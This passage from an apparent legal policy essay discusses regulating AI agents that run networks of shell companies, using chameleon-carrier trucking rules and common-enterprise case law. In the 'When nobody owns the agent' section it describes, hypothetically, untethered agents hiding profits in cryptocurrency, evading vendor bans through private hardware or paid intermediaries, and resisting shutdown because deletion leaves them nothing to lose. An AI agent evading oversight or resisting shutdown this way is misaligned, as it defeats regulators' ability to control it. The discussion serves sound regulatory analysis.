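Fourteen years later, the problem persists, and Congress is considering a bill on it. Harriet Hageman's office, in *Lawmakers attempt to show chameleon carriers’ true colors* (2026), compares the agency's work to a game of Whac-A-Mole. According to FreightWaves' *60 Minutes blows open notorious chameleon carrier network*, starting a new trucking company costs $1,000, and getting operating authority takes up to 21 days. A shutdown order also takes 21 days to come into force, so an owner who applies on the day the order arrives could have a replacement company ready in time. The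 U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026) describes a newer approach that uses biometrics and data analysis to check applicants before they register.

An order against Marsh should therefore name people and property as well as companies. It should bind Marsh and Ortiz in whatever they run next. Any new company that takes over the group's buildings, tenants or instruction files should inherit the group's record. Trucking inspectors already look for similar signs. Transport Topics' *Chameleon Carriers Undermine Roadway Safety* lists shared equipment, the same drivers and addresses, and a new registration right after a shutdown.

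Courts have accepted that a group can include companies that no longer operate. In *FTC v. Elegant Solutions, Inc.* (2022), the Ninth Circuit treated five companies in a student-loan scheme as a "common enterprise". The companies had the same owners, mixed their money, and shared buildings and some employees. Two older companies had passed their customers and staff to two new ones. The court upheld a permanent injunction, partly because the owners had repeatedly relaunched the same fraud under new names. The decision isn't binding precedent, but in another case the Ninth Circuit had also upheld a finding that 22 corporate entities and eight individuals formed a common enterprise.

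### When nobody owns the agent

In a version of the case without Marsh and Ortiz, one agent writes the instructions for companies 1 to 10, the companies have no members, and their profits go to a cryptocurrency account that nobody can connect to a person. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, calls an agent "untethered" when there is no practical way to trace its actions to someone legally accountable. This could happen because someone releases the agent that way on purpose, because its creator dies or is in a country beyond the reach of the courts, or because the agent comes from a long chain of copies.

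The regulator can still add up the $90 million if the law accepts an agent as the controller. Enforcing the limit is harder, because there is no person behind the companies to reach by piercing the corporate veil. Pearson also points out that an agent with many companies bears only a fraction of a penalty on one of them, so an order would have to cover all ten at once.

Pearson borrows two ideas from Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University who draws on the law of the sea. The first is that a court can arrest and sell a ship even if it can't find the owner. Seizure should work even better for warehouses, which can't be moved and are listed in a land registry, though it would do little about the cryptocurrency. The second is that a ship without a nationality is presumed unlawful. If the law treated an unregistered agent the same way, model vendors and data centres could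 refuse to serve it. The agent might still find a vendor that ignored the rule, run on private hardware or pay a person to open an account.

If the agent does no other harm, taking the excess $80 million and letting it keep a registered $10 million may be safer than shutting it down. Pearson warns that an agent facing deletion has nothing left to lose. Repeated shutdowns would also leave behind the agents that are best at avoiding them.

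Someone could also become its new owner. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) argues that an agent should belong to its creator if anyone can trace it to one. If nobody can, and the agent sits on a company's private server, Fagan would generally give it to that company. If it runs in a public cloud, it should go to whoever first takes control of it, much as a hunter gets a wild animal. The government could offer a bounty when an agent is worth less than the cost of catching it. Fagan opposes automatic government ownership because the government gains nothing until someone captures the agent, and its claim would discourage others from trying.

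That objection is persuasive for software hidden on a network, but much less so for warehouses, which a court can seize as soon as it finds them. A finder's rule could also help people evade a size limit. Fagan notes that creators may hide their connection to an agent while it secretly sends them its earnings. Marsh could release an agent and have a cousin "capture" it a year later, so that another $9 million would appear to have a lawful owner. Anyone who claimed an agent would therefore have to prove independence from its past controllers, and the agent's holdings would have to count towards the claimant's own limit.

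### The two unrelated companies

Companies 11 and 12 have only rented a popular model. They resemble the thousands of cab drivers in the Walkovszky case, who would also have been liable if the facts against Carlton had been enough. A finding based on weights would put the dairy cooperative $98 million over the limit and deter other businesses from using any model with many customers.

A freeze could harm the companies even if the regulator eventually cleared them. Suppose the regulator froze all twelve because a monitoring system had linked them, and the cooperative lost a $200,000 deposit when it couldn't complete a purchase. Clearing the companies a month later would not return the money. The trucking rule handles this risk fairly well. A company that asks for a review within 15 days can generally keep operating until the review ends, although officials can apply to lift that protection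 for good cause. A regulator of agents could use the same timetable and impose an immediate freeze only where it has evidence of control and good reason to think that assets are about to disappear.

Clearing the two companies should be quick. The regulator could ask who writes their instructions, who can move their money and who receives their profits. Two or three documents from each would probably be enough, and a letter closing the inquiry would reassure their lenders. If the regulator froze a company only because the two shared a model, it should compensate that company for the loss.

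The final order needs the same care. If it tells the vendor to cut off the group's agents, it should name the accounts of companies 1 to 10 rather than the model, because naming the model could also cut off the agent that manages the cooperative's warehouse.
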